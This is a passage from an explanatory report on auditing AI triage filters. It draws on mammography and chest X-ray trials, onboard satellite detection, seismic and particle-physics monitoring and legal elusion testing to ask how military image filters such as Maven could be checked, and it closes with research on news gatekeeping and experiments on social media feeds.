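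Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Sensitivity is the medical term for what earlier sections called recall, and specificity is the share of healthy women whom screening correctly clears.

| | With software | Two readers, no software |
|---|---|---|
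| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval-cancer rates correspond to about 82 women in one group and 93 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 35 percent fewer interval cancers with software to 18 percent more. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20 percent, so the software passed, but the top of the interval was only 2 percentage points below that limit.

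The improvement in sensitivity is less likely to be chance, but most of it comes from extra cancers found at screening, not from fewer interval cancers. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus interval cancers. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with software and 5.0 without, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. With the standard group's interval-cancer rate of 1.76 per 1,000, the software group's sensitivity would still have been 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.76), or 78 percent.

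Some of those extra cancers might never have caused harm. In the interim analysis, radiologists found 60 cancers in the software group that had not yet invaded the surrounding tissue, compared with 38 in the standard group. But they also found more invasive cancers in the software group, 184 compared with 165, and in the final analysis sensitivity was also higher for invasive cancers.

Gommers, quoted in the ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*, says the trial "does not support replacing health-care professionals with AI", because a radiologist still reads every examination. The readers were also mostly experienced, and all worked at one centre with one make of mammography machine. According to Yesil (2026), in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*, a larger British trial with 700,000 women at 30 sites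 is now testing software in place of the second human reader.

### Germany's PRAIM study

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) studied 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, and each could choose whether to use an AI-supported viewer for each examination.

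The viewer's software tagged the least suspicious examinations "normal" in the worklist. If a radiologist judged one of the most suspicious examinations to be clear, a safety-net feature displayed a warning, marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

The software tagged 56.7 percent of all examinations normal. The AI group consisted of 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used the viewer. The safety net issued warnings in 2,233 of their examinations, and radiologists accepted 1,077. Further tests found cancer in 204 of those women. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in AI-group examinations that the software had tagged normal.

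Radiologists' misses were checked more thoroughly than the software's, so these figures don't show that radiologists miss ten times as many cancers. The safety net prompted radiologists to look again at examinations they had cleared, but nothing prompted a second look at those tagged normal. They also read the normal-tagged examinations faster, taking a median of 16 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for examinations without a tag or a warning. The 20 cancers are only those that radiologists noticed despite the normal tag. Any that both the software and the radiologists missed would come to light only later, and Eisemann and colleagues planned two to three years of follow-up to look for them.

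The software also tagged 107,164 examinations normal in the group whose radiologists did not use the viewer. Those radiologists found 25 cancers in these examinations, or 2.3 per 10,000, compared with 1.3 per 10,000 in the AI group. Seeing the "normal" tag may have made radiologists less likely to notice a cancer, as the cueing experiments would suggest. But with only 45 cancers in total, the gap could also be due to chance or to differences between the radiologists.

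Comparing the two groups was difficult because radiologists had chosen which examinations went into each. Some used the AI viewer to read everything tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest. The usual software could enlarge all four images at once, which the AI viewer at first could not, and made it easier to discuss doubtful cases with colleagues who didn't use the AI viewer. As a result, 59.4 percent of examinations in the AI group had a normal tag, compared with 53.3 percent in the other group. Eisemann and colleagues call this reading-behaviour bias.

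An invented example shows how the bias works. Suppose there are 10,000 examinations, of which 6,000 have a normal tag and contain no cancers, while the other 4,000 contain 60. Radiologists read 5,000 of the examinations tagged normal and 1,000 of the others in the AI viewer, and read the rest without it. If the viewer doesn't affect what they find, the AI group has 15 cancers in 6,000 examinations, or 2.5 per 1,000, and the other group has 45 in 4,000, or about 11 per 1,000. The viewer appears to make radiologists miss most cancers. Comparing only the examinations without a normal tag gives the right answer, 15 per 1,000 in both groups.

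Eisemann and colleagues replaced their original analysis with one that adjusted for the tag and for which radiologists had read each examination. The adjustment changed the detection rates from 6.4 to 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software, and from 6.0 to 5.7 without it. They had learned of the problem from conversations with radiologists and the software's maker. A military unit that compared analysts' results with and without its software could be misled in the same way if analysts chose which images to open in it.

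The researchers also calculated that if nobody had read the examinations tagged normal, the detection rate would have been 16.7 percent above the standard group's, instead of 17.6 percent. The difference is small because radiologists had found only a few cancers in those examinations.

### A million Norwegian examinations

Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system*, tested removal by running a later version of the German software on 1,017,208 Norwegian examinations from 2004 to 2021. Two radiologists had read each examination at the time. Screening had found 5,977 cancers, and another 1,812 had appeared later as interval cancers. The table shows what would have happened if no one had read the lowest-scoring examinations.

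| Share set aside | Screen-detected cancers set aside | Interval cancers set aside | Remaining sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 77% |
| 50% | 21 (0.4%) | 342 (18.9%) | 76% |
| 70% | 107 (1.8%) | 625 (34.5%) | 75% |
| 90% | 423 (7.1%) | 1,116 (61.6%) | 71% |

Radiologists missed the interval cancers even when they read every image, so these cancers count towards the gross false omission rate that Bernstein and colleagues use, but not the net rate. At the 70 percent cut-off, the gross rate is 0.10 percent and the net rate is 0.015 percent. But removing images also eliminates the chance that a radiologist with more time or better support would find some of those 625 cancers.

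The same software might have helped radiologists find other cancers. The 3 percent of examinations it rated most suspicious included 344 interval cancers, 226 of which both radiologists had scored as clear. Warnings might have caught more cancers than removing examinations would have missed. But the software scored each examination as a whole, so it may have been responding to something other than the cancer. Radiologists might also have rejected some of the warnings, as they did with more than half of those they saw in PRAIM.

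Of the 107 cancers that the software missed at the 70 percent cut-off, 12 had looked suspicious to both radiologists, who each scored them at least 3 out of 5. The missed cancers tended to look different from those the software caught. Where records described the missed invasive cancers, the most common sign was an asymmetry, a patch of dense tissue with no match in the other breast. Among the cancers that the software rated most suspicious, the most common sign was a mass with spikes radiating from it.

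### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

Software that triages chest X-rays has to recognise many kinds of abnormality. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies of software that identifies normal X-rays so that radiologists need not read them. The share of X-rays removed from radiologists' workload ranged from 15 to 99.8 percent, with a weighted average of 42.3 percent. Pooled sensitivity was 97.8 percent.

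Some of the results behind the average were poor. The software that removed 99.8 percent was tested in an Indian study of just over a million X-rays. It missed 1,011 of the 3,033 abnormal ones, which is a sensitivity of 67 percent. Its false omission rate was still only 0.1 percent, because it also discarded more than a million normal images.

The reviewers conclude that such software is ready for clinical use but rate the certainty of their evidence as low. Five of the 11 studies had a high risk of bias, and only two tested the software on patients as they arrived. The larger of those two was a Moscow study led by Vasilev, who also led the review. Its software removed 54.8 percent of 575,549 X-rays, with a reported sensitivity of 99.9 percent.

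In assessing the evidence, the review treats radiologists' reports as the standard of truth. If a study relies on a single report and both the radiologist and the software miss an abnormality, the software is scored as having correctly ruled it out. Radiologists miss many abnormalities. In a Danish study included in the review, they identified 72.3 percent of abnormal X-rays in their ordinary reports, while the software identified 99.1 percent.

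Vasilev and colleagues propose running two different programs on each image and acting on the more cautious result. They expect this to eliminate clinically significant errors. If each program missed 2 percent of abnormal images and their errors were independent, both would miss the same image in only 0.04 percent of cases. But if they had been trained on similar images and tended to miss the same abnormalities, that figure could be nearly 2 percent.

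### What regulation allows

Approval of a program doesn't by itself allow a clinic to stop using radiologists. The CE mark, which shows that a product meets European requirements, covered the software in PRAIM as a device that displays and sorts mammograms to assist radiologists. Germany's screening programme, which follows a binding national guideline, still had two radiologists read every examination. The 20 cancers in examinations tagged normal were found only because radiologists still read those examinations.

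The law on software that reads images alone is less settled. Lång and colleagues call leaving the final decision to a radiologist a practical way to meet medical and legal requirements. Eisemann and colleagues want guidelines on when software could replace a second human reader, after an assessment of the risks and legal consequences. In February 2026, Bernstein and colleagues wrote that regulators and professional societies were still discussing whether software should rule out normal examinations. Vasilev and colleagues write that only a few countries have overcome the legal and practical barriers to large trials under real conditions, and they credit a special programme in Moscow with making the large study there possible.

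*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research from 2015 to 2025, finds good support for using software as a second reader, but not as an autonomous replacement for radiologists. On average, software working alone scores an examination with cancer above a healthy one in about 89 percent of randomly chosen pairs. In a new screening programme, that figure could plausibly be from 73 to 96 percent, so the review recommends local tests before use.

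### Why misses are harder to measure in war

Medicine can find out how well its filter works, for reasons that mostly don't apply in war.

An army has no registry of the launchers it missed. Even with registries, medical researchers wait years for results. MASAI's last images date from 2022 and its final results from 2026. The software can change much faster. The software used in PRAIM was updated ten times during the study. The MASAI researchers plan to store their mammograms so that they can run newer software on images whose outcomes they already know. An army could store its images too, but it would know far fewer of the outcomes.

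Doctors can also usually confirm what they have found. In MASAI's interim analysis, radiologists called back 861 women in the software group, and 244 had cancer. Further tests cleared most of the others before anyone treated them for cancer. In war, a second sensor may show whether a truck carries rockets, but sometimes the next step is a strike, which can kill the people inside and destroy the evidence. No test like a biopsy can determine whether a person is a civilian.

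Screening programmes also fix their operating points in advance and publish them. The MASAI researchers set the score for double reading and the largest acceptable rise in interval cancers beforehand, and they could have stopped the trial if too few cancers were found. The software's makers had calibrated it to give about 10 percent of examinations a score of 10, but only 7 percent received one. Outsiders can see this discrepancy because the settings were public, but they can't make the same check on Maven.

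The largest difference between medical and military triage is that tumours don't adapt to the software. Software tends to miss cancers that appear as asymmetries, but this doesn't make cancers more likely to appear that way. A launcher crew, however, can change how its vehicle looks to avoid detection. Suppose a detector misses 2 percent of launchers in the open and 50 percent of those under nets. If 5 percent of launchers are under nets, it misses about 4 percent overall. If the enemy learns of the weakness and covers 80 percent of its launchers with nets, the detector misses about 40 percent with the same software and threshold.

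## Auditing what the filter discards

The most direct way to estimate what a filter misses is to have people examine some of its discards. This works only if someone has kept them. Signals intelligence agencies delete most unmatched messages, and a drone or satellite that filters its own images may never send the ones it rejects to the ground.

### Images that never leave the satellite

Satellites record more than their radio links can carry, so engineers have begun to put detectors on board. Some satellites now analyse images in orbit and transmit only the most relevant results, according to *AI-Enabled Onboard Edge Computing for Satellite Intelligence in Disaster Management*, published by the United Nations programme UN-SPIDER. Pierson wants American intelligence satellites to do the same, partly so they stay useful when an enemy disrupts communications. The satellite company Satellogic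 promises in *Pushing Intelligence to the Edge* that such filtering can reduce transmission while "preserving all critical information".

In *AI-Based On-Board Maritime Object Detection for Earth Observation Payload Data Reduction*, Goudemant, Bobey and colleagues (2026) estimated how much a satellite would lose. They trained a detector to find vessels in 68 satellite scenes of harbours, canals and busy coasts, then compared several ways of sending the results to Earth.

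| What the satellite sends | Share of the full data | Vessels lost |
|---|---|---|
| A small crop around each detected vessel | 2.8% | 17% |
| Every image tile with at least one detection | 28.7% | 2% |
| Crops at full quality, with everything else heavily compressed | 7.7% | 0% |

Sending whole tiles saves most of the vessels the detector misses, because it usually finds another vessel in the same tile. On the open sea, where a tile rarely holds more than one vessel, this method would lose about as many as sending crops. The third method loses none, but a missed vessel reaches the ground only in a degraded image, and the researchers assumed the amount of compression instead of testing it.

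An audit needs either the compressed background or a random sample of full-quality tiles. Sending 1 percent of the tiles along with the crops would add about three tiles per scene and raise the volume sent from 2.8 to about 3.8 percent.

Auditors also have to test the version of the software that flies. To fit their detector onto a low-power processor, Goudemant and colleagues simplified its arithmetic, which cut its recall from 84 to 76 percent at the same threshold. Testing the original version on the ground would not have revealed the drop.

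*Orbit-AWARE* (Geng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a "self-blinding loop", in which an unreliable filter discards the images that would have exposed its errors. The paper proposes that satellites always keep some images chosen without using the filter's scores.

### How many discards to check

Suppose a share r of the discards contains a target. The chance that n randomly chosen discards contain none is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

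(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r ≈ 3/n

If a check of n discards finds no target, the 95 percent upper bound on the false omission rate is therefore about 3/n.

In the example of 1,000,000 tiles, the filter passes 55 targets to analysts and leaves 45 among the 998,000 discards. A 1 percent sample of the discards contains 9,980 tiles and will probably contain no target. If it contains none, the upper bound on the share of discards that are targets is 0.03 percent, or about 300 missed targets. The filter's recall could therefore be anywhere from about 15 to 100 percent.

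Analysts would have to check about 67,000 discards to find three targets on average. Even if they found exactly three, the 95 percent confidence interval for the total number of missed targets would run from about 9 to about 130, which corresponds to a recall between 86 and 30 percent. At ten seconds a tile, the check would take 186 hours, or 23 eight-hour shifts.

The bound depends on the number of tiles checked and hardly at all on the number discarded. Units that use the same detector can therefore pool their samples. But a pooled figure is an average, so it could hide a detector's failure in snow or jungle. It also means little if engineers change the software while units are still collecting tiles.

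### Errors by the person checking

These calculations assume that the checker recognises every target, which is unlikely given the low-prevalence effect. If the checker notices only a share h of the targets, the upper bound rises to 3/(n × h). If h is 40 percent, finding no targets in a sample of 9,980 tiles is consistent with up to about 750 missed targets instead of 300.

False alarms can distort the audit even more. If the checker mistakes one empty tile in 1,000 for a target, the same sample will produce about ten false targets. Scaled up to all the discards, those ten become an estimate of about 1,000 missed targets that don't exist. Someone else, or preferably another sensor, therefore has to confirm each find.

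The checker's judgement should also be independent of the filter's. *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (2024), a paper on software that searches legal documents, notes that recall estimates are valid only if relevance is judged independently, which lawyers rarely arrange. It proposes mixing blind checks into the ordinary review. A military unit could mix sampled discards into the alert queue in the same way. It would also have to remove the boxes from some of the real alerts, or analysts would know which tiles the filter had rejected.

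### Near misses and planted targets

Checking only tiles that scored just below the threshold takes much less time. In the tile example, the first 18,000 tiles below the threshold contain about 28 of the 45 missed targets, or one in 640, compared with one in 22,000 among all discards. Analysts could expect to find three missed targets after checking about 1,900 of these tiles.

The other 17 targets have lower scores and would stay hidden. Engineers probably most need to know about these, because an improvised launcher that the detector treats as background may score no higher than bare ground. A unit can cover both groups by checking many tiles near the threshold and a few from everywhere else, then adjusting the results for the different shares of tiles checked, as with verification bias.

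Engineers can also plant test targets, like those in Threat Image Projection, in the images before the detector processes them. If the detector raises alerts for 55 of 100 planted launchers, its recall for launchers of that kind is probably between 45 and 65 percent. This test requires 100 test images instead of 67,000 discards, and it takes no analyst time.

However, the result applies only to targets like the planted ones. If engineers plant tanks on open ground, they learn nothing about launchers under nets. An army could avoid bad image editing by photographing real vehicles parked under nets, but it would still test only the disguises its own staff had thought of.

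### Two detectors and what they both miss

A second detector can reveal some of the first one's misses. It also allows an estimate of the total, using a method that ecologists call capture–recapture. They catch and mark some fish, release them, catch a second batch and see what share of it is marked:

estimated total = (found by first × found by second) / found by both

Suppose there are 100 targets. The first detector finds 55, the second finds 50, and 40 are in both lists. The first detector found 40 of the second's 50, so its recall appears to be 80 percent, and the estimated total is 55 × 50 / 40, or about 69. Together the detectors have found 65 targets, so the estimate implies that about four remain when there are actually 35.

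The formula assumes that finding a target with one detector doesn't make the other more likely to find it. Independent detectors with these recalls would both find only 27 or 28 of the same targets. These two both find 40 because the same branches, nets and shadows hide targets from each of them. The second detector is still useful because it finds ten targets that the first one missed, but the estimate greatly overstates the first one's recall.

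Physicists use the same calculation at LHCb, an experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider that records only some of its particle collisions. *The LHCb Experiment* (2026) explains that they take collisions recorded because of other particles and count how often the particles under study would also have triggered a recording. A military unit could do the same with targets revealed by radio intercepts or captured documents. This should give a better estimate than using another detector trained on the same images, although a crew that hides its launcher carefully may also keep its radio off.

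### Elusion tests in lawsuits

Lawyers already sample what their software discards. In a large lawsuit, one side may have to search hundreds of thousands of files for documents relevant to the case. Software ranks the files, and people review those above a cut-off. Reviewers then read a random sample from below the cut-off to estimate what share is relevant. Lawyers call this share the elusion rate, which is the same as the false omission rate.

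*There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, from ACEDS, an association of electronic evidence specialists, works through an example with 150,000 documents. A sample of the 100,000 discarded documents puts the elusion rate, the share of discards that are relevant, between 0.06 and 0.81 percent, so the discards contain between 60 and 810 relevant documents. If the reviewers have already found 4,000, recall, the share of all relevant documents found, is between 83 and 99 percent. A sample of about 1,070 documents, three of them relevant, would give these limits. Estimating recall to within five percentage points would probably have required a sample of about 5,000.

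An analyst would learn almost nothing from a sample of 1,070 in the tile example. It would probably contain no targets, and the upper bound on missed targets would be about 2,800. Lawyers get a useful answer because 3 percent of the documents in their example are relevant, compared with 0.01 percent of the tiles.

Sampling only the discards can also overestimate recall, according to ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, which recommends sampling the documents that people have reviewed as well. Suppose that, of 5,000 relevant documents, the software discards 500 and reviewers wrongly reject another 500. A perfect check of the discards would put recall at 4,000 out of 4,500, or 89 percent, when the true figure is 80 percent. Analysts likewise reject some alerts that show real targets.

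Lawyers run these tests partly because others can demand the results. Relativity's *Project Validation and Elusion Testing*, a manual for document-review software, says that the parties receiving the documents, especially government regulators, often ask for a recall estimate. The *Model Protocol for Electronically Stored Information (ESI)* (2023), from the non-profit The Future Society and the engineers' association IEEE, gives guidance on how to validate steps that exclude documents and how large the samples should be.

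### Listening for nuclear tests

Monitoring for secret nuclear tests is closer to military surveillance. Seismic stations around the world send continuous recordings to the International Data Centre, which serves the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Software compiles a list of possible earthquakes and explosions, and analysts then produce a reviewed bulletin.

About 60 percent of the events in the bulletin came from the automatic list, according to *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (2026). Analysts added the other 40 percent, which they could do because they had the recordings as well as the list. The list also contains many false events. In the seismic data used in *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (2026), experts rejected more than 58 percent of the automatic events. If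 both figures applied to the same list, analysts would keep about 42 of every 100 automatic events and add about 28 of their own.

This check depends on analysts having time. *Prediction of the Kamchatka July 29, 2025, earthquake* (2026) recounts that after the magnitude 9.1 Sumatra earthquake in December 2004, the automatic list became too long for analysts to review. A military filter would probably also go unchecked during the busiest days of a war.

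Even the reviewed bulletin is incomplete. *International Data Centre* (2012) describes a second detector that searches the same recordings for signals resembling those of a known earthquake. The paper estimates that the bulletin missed about 600 events in one aftershock series. It extrapolates this figure from the results for one of 16 known earthquakes and suggests that the true number may be higher.

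Comparing the two lists also introduced errors. Of 109 events that seemed to be missing from the bulletin, 17 were already in it, but the automatic comparison had failed to match them. Missed matches inflate capture–recapture estimates. If someone overlooked five of the 40 matches in the two-detector example, the estimated total would rise from 69 to 79. That is closer to the real total of 100, but only because the missed matches partly offset the original underestimate.

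Engineers have used their knowledge of missed events to build better software. The older program considered only the stations that had detected something. But a real event of a given strength should register at particular stations, so silence from those stations is evidence against it. A newer program, NET-VISA, calculates an event's probability from both detections and silences, allowing for false and missed detections. It missed 60 percent fewer events than the older program, according to *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017).

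In 2017 NET-VISA was being considered as the treaty's main system, but the 2026 paper about events in June 2020 still describes the older program as the one that compiles the automatic list.

### Random samples in particle physics

Physicists plan for discards before an experiment begins, because their filters reject almost everything. Recording every proton collision at the Large Hadron Collider would produce about 40 terabits of data a second, according to *The terascale tutorial* (2024). A fast first filter, called a trigger, keeps a small fraction of the collisions, and a slower second filter selects from those. Collisions that fail the first filter "are lost for ever".

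Several experiments keep some of the data their filters would reject. *The CMS High Level Trigger* describes storing small samples of rejected data to monitor the second filter. *The Upgraded D0 Detector* explains that operators at D0, an older American experiment, could set the last filter to let through one event in every n, whether or not it met the selection criteria. The software marked these events and stored them separately so nobody would confuse them with the ones it had selected.

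Samples taken at the last filter don't include anything the first one rejected. ATLAS, another experiment at the collider, also records about ten events a second regardless of their content, according to *The ATLAS Trigger System for LHC Run 3* (2024). Physicists use these events to study the detector and to provide realistic background for simulated collisions, much as a test designer might plant a synthetic launcher in a real photograph.

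At that rate, a full day of running would produce 864,000 random events. If none of them contained a certain kind of particle, the upper bound on its rate would be about one in 288,000 events. But *Calorimeter-Based Triggers at the ATLAS Detector for Searches for Supersymmetry* (2012) gives the collider's beam-crossing rate as about 40 million per second, so the equipment could still be missing almost 140 events with that particle every second.

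*A Bottom Line for the LHC Data* (Nachman and Rubbo, 2016) proposes a larger sample that needs no extra recording. When the trigger keeps one interesting collision, the detector also records others that happened at the same moment. Because the trigger did not select those, physicists can treat them as a nearly random sample, and could even search them for particles that nobody had predicted when the experiment ran. Military image tiles also contain things the filter did not select, such as whatever is parked near a detected truck, but these are not a random sample of the landscape.

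*The design and flight of the Payload for Ultrahigh Energy Observations (PUEO)* (2026) describes an instrument that searches for very energetic particles and, like a drone with a slow radio link, collects data faster than it can transmit them. The instrument's software ranks each event and gives every rank its own chance of transmission. It usually sends events that look like real signals first, but it sends some of every kind, including man-made noise.

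Facebook and YouTube run a similar audit, in which people review random samples of what users have viewed to estimate how much rule-breaking material the software failed to remove.

### No public military audit

There appears to be no public military requirement to sample what a sensor filter discards, and no public result from any such audit. The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) reports to Congress each year on how well major systems work. According to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), it had 173 systems under oversight on 30 September 2025. The published list includes the Tactical Intelligence Targeting Access Node but not Maven. All US combatant commands now use Maven, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026).

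A system can qualify for the list if it enables a critical warfighting capability or attracts strong interest from Congress or the Pentagon. Maven seems to do both. Other offices may have tested Maven, perhaps in secret.

The Pentagon publishes general guidance, including the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). The office that issued it says in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that methods and tools for assessing such systems are "still emerging". However, the basic method for sampling discards is old and simple.

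Analysts who search images by hand currently provide an informal check on the detectors. Pierson wants software to make the first pass by default, with manual scanning only where someone can justify it. She also recommends permanent facilities for labelling images and validating models. Those facilities could run formal audits, but if manual scanning disappears before the audits begin, the military will have nothing to replace its informal check.

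The Pentagon has a good reason to keep audit results secret. If it published that its detector missed half of all launchers under nets, its enemies would hide more launchers under nets. But it could still disclose whether it audits discards, how often, and who sees the results. Europe's rules on testing airport screeners, for example, don't reveal which weapons the screeners miss.

### What an audit costs

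An audit uses transmission capacity and staff time that could go towards finding targets. Geng and colleagues measured the effect of diverting transmission capacity in a simulation with 577 images of a wildfire area, 130 of which showed badly damaged or destroyed buildings. The satellite could send only 58 images. It sent 32 of the 130 when it followed the filter's ranking, and 28 when it reserved a fixed share of its capacity for images chosen without the filter.

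The researchers' own system increased this kind of sampling when it detected signs that the filter had become unreliable, and it delivered 40. But they had arranged the images so that the filter's ranking gradually reversed, the kind of failure their system is designed to handle. A fixed random sample might compare better if the filter had always missed one type of object and no change triggered a warning.

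The simulation also showed how selected images can mislead engineers. After 48 images had reached the ground, a retrained filter looked clearly worse than the old one on those images, so the system rejected it. In the researchers' separate audit, the retrained filter was slightly better, ranking an important image above an unimportant one in about 65 percent of pairs, compared with 63 percent for the old filter.

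The larger burden may be staff time. An analyst who opens 500 alerts in an eight-hour shift spends almost a minute on each. Checking 67,000 discards would take 186 hours, enough time to open about 11,600 more alerts. In the tile example, about one in 42 alerts is real at the point where the analyst runs out of time, so opening those extra alerts would find roughly 280 targets, compared with three from the audit.

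Checking 1,900 tiles near the threshold would also find about three and would take about eight. A unit short of analysts could therefore run planted targets through the detector after every software update and check near misses every week. It would make more sense for a central team to take the large random samples, perhaps once a year for each detector and type of terrain. Those samples are still needed because only they can reveal launchers that the detector scores like bare ground and that nobody thought to plant.

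## Gatekeeping and agenda-setting by editors, recommenders and military filters

Newspaper editors also discard most of what reaches them. For one week in February 1949, an American editor kept what he rejected so that a researcher could study it. Social scientists have since studied such selection in television news and social media feeds. Their experiments measure how much a filter changes what people see, and whether that changes what they believe.

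### Mr. Gates and his box of rejected stories

The social scientist Kurt Lewin described news as travelling through channels with gates, where an item either goes further or stops. Either impartial rules or a gatekeeper, who may be a person or a group, determines what passes each gate. Lewin thought researchers should begin by finding out who the gatekeepers were.

In *The "Gatekeeper"*, first published in 1950, White (1964) studied a newspaper editor he called "Mr. Gates". He chose the national and international news for a morning paper in the American Midwest with a circulation of about 30,000. Three news agencies sent him stories, and he put the ones he rejected in a box beside his desk. At one in the morning he went through the box and wrote on each story why he had rejected it, if he could remember. This took him up to two hours a night.

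Mr. Gates received about 12,400 column inches of copy that week and printed 1,297, roughly a tenth. White emphasised how subjective his reasons were. Mr. Gates rejected one story with the note "He's too Red" and marked 16 others "Propaganda". But White's counts also show how much depended on space. Of about 1,330 reasons, 423 were that the event was not worth reporting, and some 640 were that the page was full or the story had come too late. A story with a good chance of reaching the front page at 7:30 might not get in at 11. Mr. Gates's standard rose as his page filled, much as a detection threshold rises when a unit has too few analysts.

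Mr. Gates could also write "No space" on a story when he objected to its content. All three agencies sent a story in which an American cardinal criticised press coverage of another cardinal's trial. Mr. Gates rejected the first version as propaganda, the second with the note "No space—pure propaganda" and the third with "Would pass". He later admitted to a prejudice against "a publicity-seeking minority with headquarters in Rome". White could connect the rejections to this prejudice because he had the rejected stories, Mr. Gates's reasons and his answers to questions. An engineer who stores the images a detector rejects also has their scores, but a score of 0.41 doesn't explain why the detector rejected a truck.

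Other people shaped Mr. Gates's choice before he made it. Human interest, international politics and national politics were the three largest categories in both the copy he received and what he printed. White reports that when Walter Gieber studied 16 Wisconsin editors in the same job in 1956, he found that they were passive and did not examine what the agencies sent in a truly critical way. An editor's employer matters too. *The roots of a sociology of news* (Reese and Ballinger, 2001) discusses White's article alongside Warren Breed's 1955 study of how news organisations teach reporters to follow policy.

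### How coverage affects what people think is important

Agenda-setting is the theory that news coverage influences which issues people consider important, even if it doesn't change their opinions on those issues. McCombs and Shaw tested it during the 1968 US presidential election (*The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, 1972). They interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not definitely decided how to vote, and asked what the government should concentrate on. They also measured how much coverage each issue received in the nine newspapers, magazines and television broadcasts that supplied almost all of the town's political news.

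The voters' priorities closely matched the coverage, with a correlation of 0.967 for major news items and 0.979 for minor ones, where 1 would be a perfect match. However, the study's tables list only five main issues, and a high correlation is easier to get by chance with so few. Newspapers might have been covering what voters already cared about, or papers and voters might have been responding to the same events. McCombs and Shaw acknowledged that their correlations did not prove the theory.

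Experiments gave better evidence of causation. In *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs* (1982), Iyengar, Peters and Kinder invited residents of New Haven, Connecticut, to watch the previous evening's news on four consecutive days. The researchers had secretly edited old stories into some of the broadcasts. Before the first experiment, one group ranked defence sixth among eight national problems. After watching 18 minutes of stories about weaknesses in American defences, spread over several days, they ranked it second. Its rank stayed about the same in a group that saw none of these stories.

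In a second experiment, extra news stories moved pollution from fifth to second and defence from sixth to fourth in viewers' ranking of problems by importance. Extra stories about inflation had no effect, but viewers had already rated its importance at an average of 18.5 out of 20, so it could hardly rise. Viewers also gave the problems they had seen on the news more weight when judging the president's performance, an effect called priming. The groups had only 13 to 15 people each, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

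In a much larger test, reported in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (2017), researchers recruited 48 mostly small news outlets and randomly chose when groups of them would publish articles on agreed subjects. Over the following week, the articles added Twitter posts on the broad policy area equal to about 63 percent of a normal day's volume, an average increase of about 9 percent per day.

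### Matters that nobody decides

In 1962 the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that researchers who studied power only by watching decisions missed much of it. People can also exercise power by confining decisions to "safe" issues, which Bachrach and Baratz called nondecision-making. Suppose a town's largest employer pollutes the river, and the council never discusses it because members fear losing the jobs. A researcher who counts council votes will find no sign of the company's influence.

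When a triage algorithm scores a launcher below the threshold, analysts don't see it, so nobody decides against striking or investigating it. A researcher who studied only analysts' verdicts would miss these launchers and see a person making every recorded decision.

*Nondecisions and Power* (1975) objects that Bachrach and Baratz failed to separate covert control from general biases in how a community works, and that their approach did not help researchers test their theory. Covert control would mean that someone set a military filter to hide a certain kind of object, while a bias could arise simply because the training images came from deserts. The analyst would miss the object in both cases, but the remedies differ. The theory is easier to test on a filter than on a town council, though, because if a unit stores what the filter discards, researchers can search it for matters that should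 have reached a person.

### Experiments that changed social media feeds

Recommender systems, the software that orders posts on social media, select from far more material than Mr. Gates did. Researchers can change the selection for thousands of randomly chosen users and measure the effects.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics on experiments that changed users' feeds during the 2020 US election. Researchers replaced the usual ranking with a feed that put the newest posts first (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). Nyhan, Settle and colleagues showed some of 23,377 users fewer posts from people, pages and groups that shared their politics (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 2023). Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues showed users fewer posts from sources that repeatedly published misinformation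 (*Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, 2026).

Other researchers studied X, formerly Twitter, without the company's help. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 people for a week, so that they saw either fewer or more posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid 4,965 users in 2023 to use either X's ranked feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks.

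The table separates what people saw from what they believed. Its figures for the newest-first feed come from *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023). Degrees measure warmth towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Change to the feed | Effect on what people saw | Effect on what they believed or felt |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first on Facebook | Share from untrustworthy sources up by more than two thirds, uncivil posts down by almost half | No significant change in polarisation or election knowledge |
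| Fewer like-minded sources (Nyhan and colleagues) | Share from such sources 36 percent instead of 54 | No measurable change on eight measures |
| Fewer untrustworthy sources (Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues) | Such content down by about 70 percent | No measurable change |
| Fewer hostile posts on X (Piccardi and colleagues) | Such posts down by 91 percent | 2.1 degrees warmer |
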